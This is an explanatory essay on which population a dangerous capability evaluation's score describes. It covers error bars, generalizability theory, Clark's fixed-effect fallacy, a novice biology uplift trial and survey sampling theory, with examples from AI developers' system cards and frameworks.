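# Which population a dangerous capability evaluation estimates, and how that affects deployment decisions

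## What does a dangerous capability evaluation measure, and what is decided with the score?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out, or help a person carry out, tasks that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies that train the most capable models run these evaluations before a release and at intervals during training, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run some of their own. Developers compare the results with a threshold, a score or capability level that, once reached, triggers safeguards, further review or a decision not to deploy.

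Most evaluations are structured like exams. They consist of items, or tasks, each a single question or exercise. The model runs one or more times on each item, and a grader marks each run, or attempt. Depending on the task, the grader may be an answer key, a program that checks whether an attack worked, or a specialist with a rubric. The evaluator averages the marks and reports a score, often as a percentage.

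### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, contains an evaluation small enough to follow from beginning to end. It starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a given harm, by what route, and what an AI model would add. In this one, a well-resourced team wants to develop a new kind of biological weapon. Such a team would ordinarily have to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists, and the worry is that a model could replace the specialist.

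Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic chose to test a skill that many such projects would need, the design of biological sequences. It calls success at this a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to design new ones.

The task came from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number that reflects a laboratory measurement, but nobody tells it what was measured. It has two hours of computing time to predict the numbers for more sequences and then propose new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno had never published the data, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. Anthropic ran each model eight times, and Dyno graded the attempts with the same rubric it had used for 57 human participants since 2018.

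Anthropic compared the average with the 75th percentile of the human participants and with the best human participant. Opus 5 passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design.

Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 stays below its threshold for novel weapons, citing weaknesses in longer work. In one trial, a model had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign and deliver 30 designs. Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model from the same company, delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs and none in the other. Three runs are little evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale, but they influenced its final judgment more than the RNA task score did. It released Opus 5 with the same level of protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

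The RNA evaluation is unusual in having a single item. Eight attempts at it show how consistent the model is on that problem, but very little about how it would do on another. Other evaluations spread their attempts across more items. In one from the same document, the model has to produce DNA fragments that would evade gene synthesis companies' screening, for each of ten pathogens.

### What a threshold triggers

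Developers publish policies that attach consequences to levels of capability. The table gives the levels most relevant here, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Level | What a model at this level could do | What the developer then requires |
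|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses |
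| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Such safeguards during development as well |

These levels are described in words, so somebody has to connect them to test scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company does this. Automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that the company sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. The results go to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which can find that the model has reached the capability level, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts. The group considers all the available evidence, including how sound the evaluations were, so a score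 above or below the indicative threshold does not bind it. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Anthropic links evaluations to thresholds more loosely. It says in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Judgments under the policy can also be tentative. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, a view the company held "with some uncertainty".

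Although the process leaves this room for judgment, its results can delay a model's development and release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Later that month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical on September 1, the first of the company's models to reach that level. By then OpenAI had held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient for release.

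In the August announcement, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, though it had not established that it was. What an evaluation can rule out depends as much on the uncertainty around the score as on the score itself.

### The statistical terms

A population is everything a question is about. It may be real and finite, like the registered voters of a city, or hypothetical, like all the hands a card dealer could deal. A sample is the part of the population that someone has observed. The estimand is the exact quantity that a reported figure estimates. In a poll, it might be the share of all registered voters who favour a candidate.

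In a made-up evaluation, a model attempts each of 60 tasks ten times. It solves 18 tasks on every attempt, fails 30 on every attempt, and solves each of the remaining 12 on six attempts out of ten. That makes 252 successes in 600 attempts, a score of 42%.

The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically fall from the estimand if the study were repeated many times. The simplest formula divides the standard deviation of the task scores, or how widely they scatter around their average, by the square root of the number of tasks. Here the standard deviation is about 0.446 and the square root of 60 is about 7.75, so the standard error is 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points.

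A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, if the study were repeated many times, would produce ranges containing the estimand about 95% of the time. The usual method extends the range 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which gives 31% to 53% for the 60 tasks. "Error bar" generally means either this interval or the standard error.

A developer who wants to clear a model for release worries that the model is more capable than it looked, and has little reason to care whether it is less capable. A one-sided bound is appropriate here because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. In the example, the upper 95% bound is 51.5%, which is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. If the threshold were 50%, the model would have scored eight points below it, but the developer still could not rule out, at that level of confidence, that its true score was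 above the threshold.

### A score on sixty tasks

A model's true score depends on which set of tasks it is defined over. The 42% was measured on 60 tasks, but the decision concerns tasks that nobody ran, either those an attacker would ask the model to do next year or those the model might attempt inside a real network.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have learned the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The original score was accurate for the flaws in ExploitBench, but OpenAI needed to know how the model would do on others. Anthropic is similarly not confident that a difference between two models on its DNA screening test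 would carry over to comparable real-world tasks.

An error bar describes how much a score would change if the evaluator repeated the evaluation. Repeating it can mean more than one thing, so widening the error bar is not a straightforward way to express doubt about the score.

Suppose the evaluator in the example keeps the same 60 tasks and lets the model make ten new attempts at each. If we take the record at face value, the model will again solve the 18 tasks it always solves and fail the 30 it always fails, so only the scores on the other 12 can change. Each of those scores would shift by roughly 16 percentage points from one batch of ten attempts to the next, but these shifts largely average out over 60 tasks. The overall score therefore has a standard error of about 0.9 points and a 95% interval from 40% to 44%.

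Now suppose the evaluator writes 60 new tasks of the same kind and runs those. The new list might contain 23 tasks that the model always solves, or 14. This variation can change the score much more than the 12 tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and the calculation with 5.8 points accounts for it. The resulting interval runs from 31% to 53%, six times as wide as the other, although both are calculated from the same 600 results. A threshold of 50% falls inside the wide interval and well outside the narrow one.

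Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different quantities, and 42% is the estimate for both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two quantities separate names in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, the summary of a longer technical publication, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST staff tested 22 language models on public benchmarks and noted that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST adds that evaluators often report the plain average without making clear which of the two they are estimating.

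Readers learn very little from a score of "42%, plus or minus 2" unless the evaluator also says whether the interval reflects only repeated attempts at the same tasks or new tasks as well. The interval that includes new tasks is wider, but it covers only tasks of the same kind as the original ones, and an attacker may try other kinds.

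## Which populations could the score describe?

In the made-up evaluation, a model scored 42% on 60 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Let pᵢ be its true success rate on task i, the share of attempts that would succeed if it kept attempting the task forever. Every reading of the 42% is an average of these rates, but the readings differ in which tasks they include and how much each task counts. The table lists four populations, from narrowest to widest.

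| Population | Estimand | What an evaluator who reads the 42% this way could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed items: the n = 60 tasks in the test | (1/n) Σ pᵢ over the n tasks | "If the model attempted these 60 tasks again, it would succeed on about 42% of attempts." |
| Item bank: a finite list of N tasks, say 400, that includes the 60 | (1/N) Σ pᵢ over all N tasks | "If we ran all 400 tasks in our bank, the model would score about 42%." |
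| Superpopulation: an imagined, usually infinite supply of similar tasks | E[p], the expected success rate on a task from that supply | "On new tasks of this kind, the model would score about 42%." |
| Threat-relevant population: the tasks that a real attack or failure would involve | Σ wⱼpⱼ, where wⱼ is how much task j matters to the harm and the weights add up to 1 | "Counting each task by its importance to an attack, the model would succeed about 42% of the time." |

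NIST's benchmark accuracy is the fixed-set score, and its generalized accuracy is the superpopulation score. An item bank falls between the two. An evaluator might write 400 tasks but run only 60 of them on each model, to save money or to keep the rest from leaking. Because the bank is an actual list, choosing the 60 at random is enough to justify a claim about the other 340.

The questions in a superpopulation aren't listed anywhere. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe the questions in a benchmark as draws from an "implicitly defined" distribution. The benchmark's writers choose some questions, and nobody records which others they might have chosen.

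### Similar tasks and threat-relevant tasks

Suppose 40 of the 60 tasks are short ones in which the model has to find a flaw in a program, and the other 20 are long ones in which it has to move through a company's network after a break-in. The model averages 55% on the short tasks and 16% on the long ones, or 42% overall.

The superpopulation of "tasks like these" is whatever the team would produce if it kept writing tasks in the same way. It would write two short tasks for every long one, so the superpopulation score would stay at 42%. That ratio may exist only because short tasks are quicker to write and easier to grade.

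The weights in the threat-relevant population depend on facts outside the test: who the attackers are, what they can already do without the model, and which software their targets run. If most of an attack's difficulty lies inside the network, the long tasks might get three quarters of the weight, and the model's score would be 26%. Another group might have its own people for the network stage and want the model almost entirely to find flaws. For that group, the short tasks might get 90% of the weight, and the score would be 51%, just over the 50% threshold in the earlier example.

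A larger test would not show which figure is right. With 6,000 tasks in the same two-to-one ratio, the evaluator would have a very precise estimate of the 42% figure but would still have to choose the weights. Reweighting works only for task types in the test. If the attack depends on a third type, such as persuading an employee to hand over a password, the evaluator has no success rate to weight.

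### Enumerative and analytic studies

The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought many statistical mistakes came from confusing two kinds of study. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes them by the action that follows. In an enumerative study, people will act on the material they studied. For example, a buyer samples a shipload of ore to estimate its value and decide how much to offer. The offer doesn't depend on why the ore is rich or poor.

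People use an analytic study to decide how to act on the process that produced the material they studied. For example, a farmer compares two varieties of wheat from last year's crop only to decide which to plant next.

Deming told the two apart by asking whether a complete sample would answer the question. Assaying the whole shipload would answer the buyer's question, apart from any faults in the assay, but a farmer who weighed every grain of last year's harvest would still be unsure about next year's.

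A deployment decision is analytic by this criterion. Even if a developer ran all 400 tasks in its bank thousands of times each and knew the bank score exactly, it would not know how the model will perform on the tasks users bring to it after release, with tools and targets that may not exist yet.

Parts of the process are still enumerative. Running the test enough times can show whether a model passed one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds, but whether the model has reached the capability level that the threshold is supposed to indicate is an analytic question.

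One difference between a released model and a crop is that the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same until the developer changes them. Some of what the evaluator tested is therefore what people will use, but the conditions around it change. Deming noted that the results of an analytic study hold only under the conditions of the test, such as the soil, the rainfall, the duration of the trial and the range of voltage. For an AI model, those conditions would include the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the user's skill.

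Deming therefore concluded that a statistician can reduce the sampling error in an enumerative study to any level the client will pay for, but nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because nobody has data on future conditions. In one of his examples, an airline assured him by letter that nine of its new aircraft would fly 1,250 hours of tests "under all conditions" before entering service. He asked how past tests could cover every future condition. After that, he required engineers to specify in advance the range of stress they would test and to explain that the results held only within that range.

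Statistical theory gives no assurance that a pattern will last, so that judgment has to rest on knowledge of the subject. Deming once worked with a railway whose tests over two years showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the weight of iron ore pellets in each car. The finding was useful for the following year because the railway's engineers and accountants were confident that the pattern would last.

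Statisticians who are willing to assume a model of how future cases resemble past ones can compute a risk, so Deming's conclusion is too strong for them. Deming granted that formulas for doing this exist but called them weak and conditional. In a dangerous capability evaluation, statisticians would have to assume something about how the tasks in the test relate to the tasks in an attack.

Deming gave more credit to analytic studies that find a difference. A trial on unusual patients in one hospital, chosen for convenience, can still establish that two drugs differ substantially, and he counted that as real but incomplete knowledge. Dangerous capability evaluations have a similar asymmetry. If a model builds a working attack on a flaw it has never seen, the evaluator knows it can do so, even if the test was an odd choice. If the model fails on 30 tasks, the evaluator knows only that it failed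 on those tasks under those conditions.

### Dimensions other than tasks

An evaluator who repeated the whole evaluation could change more than the tasks. They can treat each of the following as fixed or as a sample from a larger population.

| Dimension | If fixed, the result is about | If a sample, the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The runs on record | All the runs the model might produce on the same task |
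| Prompts and tools | This wording and this software | Other wordings and software that users might choose |
| Graders | This grader with this rubric | Any grader whom the evaluator would accept |
| Model snapshots | The exact version in the test | Other versions too, such as later updates |
| Human comparators | The people who took the test | Everyone with similar training |

Anthropic's RNA evaluation has one fixed task, one fixed rubric and a sample of eight attempts. The 57 human participants could be treated as either a fixed group or a sample. Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of those 57 people, but extending that result to specialists in general requires treating them as a sample of specialists. A comparison with the best participant is even harder to generalize, because a larger group would probably have included someone better.

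Extra attempts at a question don't sample the other dimensions. Jo and Wilson argue that changes in phrasing, sampling settings and context shift a model's performance systematically, whereas standard test theory treats errors as random noise. A benchmark question usually has a single phrasing, so if that phrasing suits a model badly, ten attempts will all have the same disadvantage.

Educational psychologists keep track of all this with a method called generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for exams, where a pupil's mark depends partly on which examiner and which questions the pupil happened to get. They set it out in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan gave a standard account in 2001.

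The analyst first names the object of measurement, meaning the things to be distinguished by their scores, such as pupils or AI models. The analyst then lists the other dimensions, which the theory calls facets, and declares each one fixed or random. A random facet is a sample from a wider set of conditions that the analyst would accept equally well. Next, the analyst estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the objects, from each facet, and from interactions between them. For example, there is an interaction if two examiners rank the same pupils differently.

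Whether the examiners are declared random or fixed determines what counts as error. If they are random, their disagreement over the ranking is error, because other examiners would have produced another ranking. The exam measures the average opinion of fixed examiners, so their disagreement doesn't count as error.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 short texts by learners of English, five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, producing 7,200 marks. Most studies check consistency only by having one model repeat its grading with one wording. In the example, the marks from these repeats agree almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

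The marks are less reliable once other wordings and other models count as equally acceptable. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between the texts, when the aim is to rank them. It is only 0.74 for a single mark from one model with one wording. Averaging over all four wordings and all three models raises it to 0.93. In that average, real differences between the texts contribute a variance of 1.089 and error contributes 0.079, of which 0.051 comes from the models ranking the texts differently.

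If the analyst instead treats the three models as fixed, the 0.051 counts as signal rather than error, and the coefficient rises from 0.93 to 0.98 although no mark has changed. As Kishore points out, the higher figure is legitimate only for the narrower claim about how these three models mark the texts.

Comparing scores with a threshold requires a stricter version of the coefficient. A harsh grader who marks every text one point lower doesn't change the ranking but can push a score below the threshold. The version for absolute scores counts such differences in severity as error, which lowers the coefficient for Kishore's single mark from 0.74 to 0.67.

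Even if a facet is declared random, estimating how much it varies requires enough samples from it. In Kishore's data, the estimated variance in severity between grading models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval is this wide because three models are too few to estimate how much models in general differ. Kishore's advice for such cases includes reporting the intervals, or treating the models as fixed and limiting the claim to those three.

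*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures AI systems, so it is closer to a capability evaluation. Nine language models graded answers from 42 systems, made by running 14 models in three prompt configurations each. Some graders systematically favour some systems. Adding questions cannot average this bias out, because a grader's bias is the same on every question.

With one grader, the coefficient therefore has a ceiling. For MT-Bench, a public set of conversational questions, Anand puts the ceiling at 0.60 if all nine graders are acceptable, including one deliberately weak model and one outdated one, and at 0.80 if only the six current models are. The grading method matters even more. The ceiling rose to 0.99 when graders compared two answers side by side instead of marking each answer alone. A dangerous capability evaluation that relies on one grader and a rubric could have the same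 problem, and adding a thousand tasks would not reveal it.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Analysts who use generalizability theory are expected to state what they hold fixed. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that researchers who studied language had been holding their words fixed without noticing. In a typical experiment, participants might respond to 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the researcher would compare the response times. The usual analysis treated the participants as a random sample and the words as fixed. A significant result meant that new participants would probably show the same difference on the same 40 words, but researchers reported it as a fact about nouns and verbs in general.

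Words vary, just as people do. If a few of the 20 verbs are rare, nearly every participant will respond to them slowly, and verbs will look slower than nouns. Adding participants makes this accidental difference look more convincing, because they all see the same rare verbs. Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. He asked how many researchers committed it and answered "almost everyone", in a passage quoted in volume 27 of the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*.

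His remedy was a test that accounts for both sources of variation. The researcher computes two statistics, F1, which treats participants as random, and F2, which treats words as random. Clark's min-F′ combines them as F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2), which is always smaller than either. If F1 is 8 and F2 is 5, min-F′ is 40/13, or about 3.1. In an experiment of ordinary size, a value has to exceed roughly 4 to be significant, so F1 and F2 would each be significant here but min-F′ would not.

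Most of those who replied accepted the problem but disputed the remedy. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found in 1976 simulations that, in extreme cases, either F1 or F2 alone could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that min-F′ was too conservative when words differed little from one another, so it could miss real effects.

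Many researchers compromised by accepting a result if F1 and F2 were both significant. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen showed in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999) that this compromise still yields too many false positives. They also argued that the right analysis depends on the experiment's design. If researchers match the two groups of words for frequency and length, or use every word in both conditions, differences between individual words largely cancel out and F1 is less misleading.

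Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommend a later solution, a single statistical model in which people and items both vary at random. The model should also let the effect differ from person to person, and from item to item where the design allows. They illustrate the general problem with a pet-food company that compares two recipes over 28 days. The company has data on 56 meals from only seven cats, and a new cat may have different tastes.

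In an AI evaluation, the attempts correspond to Clark's participants and the tasks to his words. The 600 attempts in the made-up example cover only 60 tasks, much as the 56 meals cover seven cats. The point about matched designs also applies when two models attempt the same tasks, because an unusually easy task raises both scores and mostly drops out of the difference. But if an evaluator compares one model with a threshold of 50%, nothing offsets the effect of unusually easy tasks on its score, so Clark's objection applies fully.

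An evaluator can validly treat tasks as fixed when claiming only that a model scored 42% on a named test and would score about the same again. The fallacy is to calculate the error bar for that claim and attach it to a broader one.

### A trial with many people and five tasks

When an evaluation tests whether a model helps people, the population its score describes also depends on who those people are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off.

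The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, and no human guidance beyond training in safety and in using language models. They worked on five tasks: accurate pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. Together, the tasks model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

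The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a much lower success rate with language models and with one more than two and a half times as high. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

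Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they found, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The tasks in this result are fixed, because the researchers defined their main estimand in advance as the difference between the groups in the share of participants who complete these three tasks. Adding a thousand novices would narrow the interval, but the result would still cover only these tasks. Concluding from the trial that language models do not help novices with biology would repeat the error that Clark described and would also mistake an inconclusive result for a negative one.

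The 153 participants are only loosely a sample of novices, because they were recruited through advertisements and 81% were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to groups, which supports a comparison among these people. Extending the result to other novices requires assuming that they would respond in much the same way, and someone with a strong motive and months to spare might not.

Hong and colleagues also tried to generalize beyond their five tasks. After the trial, they fitted a statistical model in which both people and tasks vary, and used it to predict results for hypothetical people and tasks. They estimate that language models multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, and the statistical model gives a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

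This is a superpopulation estimate, and they read its upper end as probably ruling out a larger effect. For the three central tasks, the same model's estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The range for unseen tasks is proportionally hardly wider. Five tasks provide little evidence about how much the benefit varies from task to task, so the upper limit of 2.62 depends heavily on the model's assumptions about that variation.

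The score describes the threat-relevant population less well. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, split the procedure into separate tasks, and simplified the cloning. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk. The result is also specific to the AI models that participants used. They began with the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and GPT-5 became available on day 28. Anyone who applies the result to Claude Opus 5 or Astra has to assume that models a year newer would help novices no more than those did.

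## What is the dispute between design-based and model-based inference?

A random draw of 60 tasks from a bank of 400 justifies a claim about the other 340 because it gives every task a known chance of selection. Tasks that an evaluator writes by hand have no such selection probabilities, so any claim about other tasks depends on an assumption about how they resemble the 60 the evaluator wrote.

Survey statisticians have argued since the 1930s about how to justify generalizing from a sample to a population. In design-based inference, the values in the population are fixed numbers, most of them unknown, and all the probabilities come from the random procedure that selected the sample. In model-based inference, the values are outcomes of a random process, which the statistician describes with a model. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025), which favours design-based inference,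 calls the idea of sampling from an infinite superpopulation "largely allegorical". The table applies both approaches to the bank of 400 tasks.

| | Design-based | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| What changes in an imagined repetition | Which 60 tasks the draw selects | The success rates of the tasks |
| What stays the same | The success rates of all 400 tasks | The 60 tasks in the sample |
| An estimate is unbiased if | It is right on average over all the samples the draw could have produced | It is right on average over all the outcomes the model allows, given this sample |
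| What would make the error bar wrong | A draw that departed from the stated procedure | A model that misdescribes the tasks |

### Neyman's argument for random selection

In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep, because the government was about to destroy the originals. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics, such as the birth rate, would match the national averages. Statisticians call this purposive selection. The seven averages matched, but the averages of other characteristics often did not. The distributions matched even less well, including those of the seven characteristics used to choose the districts.

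Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that purposive selection itself was at fault. It gives sound estimates only if the quantity of interest has a particular relationship, usually linear, to the characteristics used to match the sample to the population. Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from linear. In most surveys, checking this would require the kind of exhaustive inquiry that the sample was meant to replace. He wrote that when purposive selection gives good results, they are due to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

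Random selection requires no such hypothesis. A statistician with a reasonably large random sample can calculate what Neyman proposed to call a confidence interval, which will miss the true value no more often than a limit fixed in advance, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". He called a sampling method "representative" only if it offers this guarantee, and the method remains representative even when a particular sample turns out to be unusual. He added in a footnote that without random selection or some other random variation, there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors".

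Neyman recommended stratified random sampling, which divides the population into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each. On his advice, a research institute surveying Polish workers divided the country into 113 strata containing 123,383 small census districts, and drew 1,621 of those districts. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and compared the Italian method to staking £100 on a single bet.

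Valliant (2025) reports that the statistician R. A. Fisher, in the discussion of Neyman's paper, argued that randomization was good for designing a study but not for analysing its results. Model-based statisticians later developed this argument into a full theory.

### Inclusion probabilities and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator

Earlier random samples usually gave every unit the same chance of selection. Neyman's theory of stratified sampling dropped this requirement, as J. N. K. Rao (2011) explains in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*. The chance that the draw selects unit i is called its inclusion probability, written πᵢ. It must be above zero for every unit, and the statistician must know it for each unit in the sample.

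Suppose the bank of 400 tasks contains 300 short ones and 100 long ones, and an evaluator draws 30 of each. Each short task has an inclusion probability of 30/300, or 0.1, and each long task has an inclusion probability of 30/100, or 0.3. As in the earlier example, the model succeeds on 55% of attempts at the short tasks and 16% at the long ones. The plain average over the 60 sampled tasks is 35.5%, which underestimates the success rate for the whole bank because long tasks make up half the sample but only a quarter of the bank.

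The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, corrects for this. It divides each observed value by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, over the units in the sample

Each short task in the sample therefore stands for ten tasks in the bank, and each long one for three and a third. The success rates of the 30 short tasks add up to 16.5, and multiplying by ten gives 165. Those of the long tasks add up to 4.8, and multiplying by three and a third gives 16. The estimated total is 181, and dividing by 400 gives a bank score of 45.3%.

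The estimator is unbiased because each task's contribution, averaged over all possible draws, equals its true value. Task i contributes yᵢ/πᵢ when the draw selects it, which happens with probability πᵢ, and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is yᵢ. This requires no assumptions about the tasks, so it holds whether their success rates are similar, widely scattered or all zero.

But the estimator fails for a task whose inclusion probability is zero, because the sample can never include it and weighting other tasks can't make up for its absence. An unbiased standard error also requires that every pair of units have some chance of appearing in the sample together. Real surveys often break this rule. Richard Valliant's *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling* (2022) gives the example of taking units at regular intervals from a sorted list. Some pairs can never appear together,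 so statisticians usually calculate the error as if the sample came from a different procedure. Valliant calls this the PISE method, for "pretend it's something else".

### Godambe's theorem

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is one of many unbiased estimators, and statisticians usually choose among them by looking for the smallest variance. In ordinary regression, a classic theorem identifies the best linear unbiased estimator, where "linear" means that the estimator is a weighted sum of the observations.

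V. P. Godambe proved in *A Unified Theory of Sampling From Finite Populations* (1955) that no linear unbiased estimator of a finite population's average has the smallest variance for every possible set of values in that population. The theorem covers estimators whose weights may depend on which units are in the sample.

Debabrata Basu later gave a short proof of a broader version, covering all unbiased estimators, that shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an evaluator guesses a success rate for each of the 400 tasks before drawing any. To estimate the total, the evaluator adds the sum of the 400 guesses to a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of their total error, calculated from the 60 tasks that the model attempts. This estimator is unbiased even if the guesses are terrible. If the guesses are all correct, the errors are zero and every possible sample gives the exact total.

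A second evaluator with different guesses has an estimator that would have zero variance if those guesses were true. A single estimator could match every evaluator's only if it had zero variance whatever the true success rates are, which requires testing every item in the bank.

The theorem has exceptions. *On UMV-estimators in survey sampling* (1973) notes that it does not cover "unicluster" designs, in which any two possible samples are either identical or have no unit in common. An evaluator who splits the bank into fixed, non-overlapping booklets and chooses one at random is using such a design. The theorem also does not apply if the evaluator discards the labels that connect each value to its unit. In *On Uniformly Minimum Variance Estimation in Finite Populations* (1976), Carl-Erik Särndal showed that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is then the best unbiased one for any design with a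 fixed sample size. But discarding the labels loses useful information, such as which tasks are long.

A second result by Godambe, from 1966, was more troubling because it concerned the likelihood, which much of statistics relies on. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data would be under each possible state of the world. In a design-based analysis, the only random event is the selection of the 60 tasks, and the probability of selecting them is the same whether the model would solve all of the other 340 or none. The likelihood therefore rules out populations that contradict the 60 observed values but gives no reason to prefer any of the rest.

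These results unsettled the field because they left it without the usual ways of justifying a method. Design-based statisticians could still show that an estimator was unbiased and calculate its standard error, but they had no general theory for choosing one estimator over another. In *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, Richard Royall writes that all attempts to fill this gap failed, including some of his own. He concluded that the gap came from insisting that all probabilities in an analysis come from random selection.

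### Royall's case for prediction

Royall's alternative starts from the observation that a sample leaves only part of the population unknown. Once an evaluator has results for 60 tasks in a bank of 400, estimating the bank score means predicting the results for the other 340.

His main example uses a sample of 32 American hospitals. A statistician knows how many beds each one has and how many patients it discharged in one month. The sample hospitals discharged 3.1 patients per bed, so a good prediction for an unobserved hospital with 400 beds is 1,240 patients. To estimate the total for a whole population of hospitals, the statistician adds the predictions for the unobserved hospitals to the known discharges for the 32.

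Royall states the model this reasoning depends on. It assumes that a hospital with x beds is expected to have βx discharges, where β is the same for all hospitals, and that the variance around that expectation is proportional to x. Under this model, the ratio estimator just described is the best linear unbiased estimator. Godambe had shown that this kind of optimal answer was impossible, but it is possible here because "unbiased" and "best" now refer to the model's probabilities rather than those of the draw.

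If the unobserved hospitals were in France, nobody would use the American figure of 3.1 for them. Royall points out that this would still be true if the statistician had sampled at random from a list of hospitals in both countries and happened to draw only American ones. Confidence in the prediction comes from believing that the same model fits the observed and unobserved hospitals, and random selection cannot replace that belief.

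His strongest criticism concerns samples that look unbalanced. Suppose an evaluator draws 60 tasks from the bank of 300 short and 100 long ones, giving every task the same chance. Samples will contain 45 short tasks on average, but about 7% will contain at least 50. With 50 short tasks and 10 long ones, and the same success rates as before, the sample average is 48.5%, compared with a bank score of 45.3%.

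In the design-based sense, the sample average is unbiased because the errors from draws with too many short tasks and draws with too few cancel out in the long run. But the evaluator has only this draw and can see that it contains too many short tasks. Royall calls the design-based definition of bias mathematically valid but misleading for inference from a given sample. Valliant connects this criticism to the conditionality principle. Under that principle, statisticians must take as given any feature of the data whose probabilities do not depend on the unknown quantity, and the selection of tasks is one such feature.

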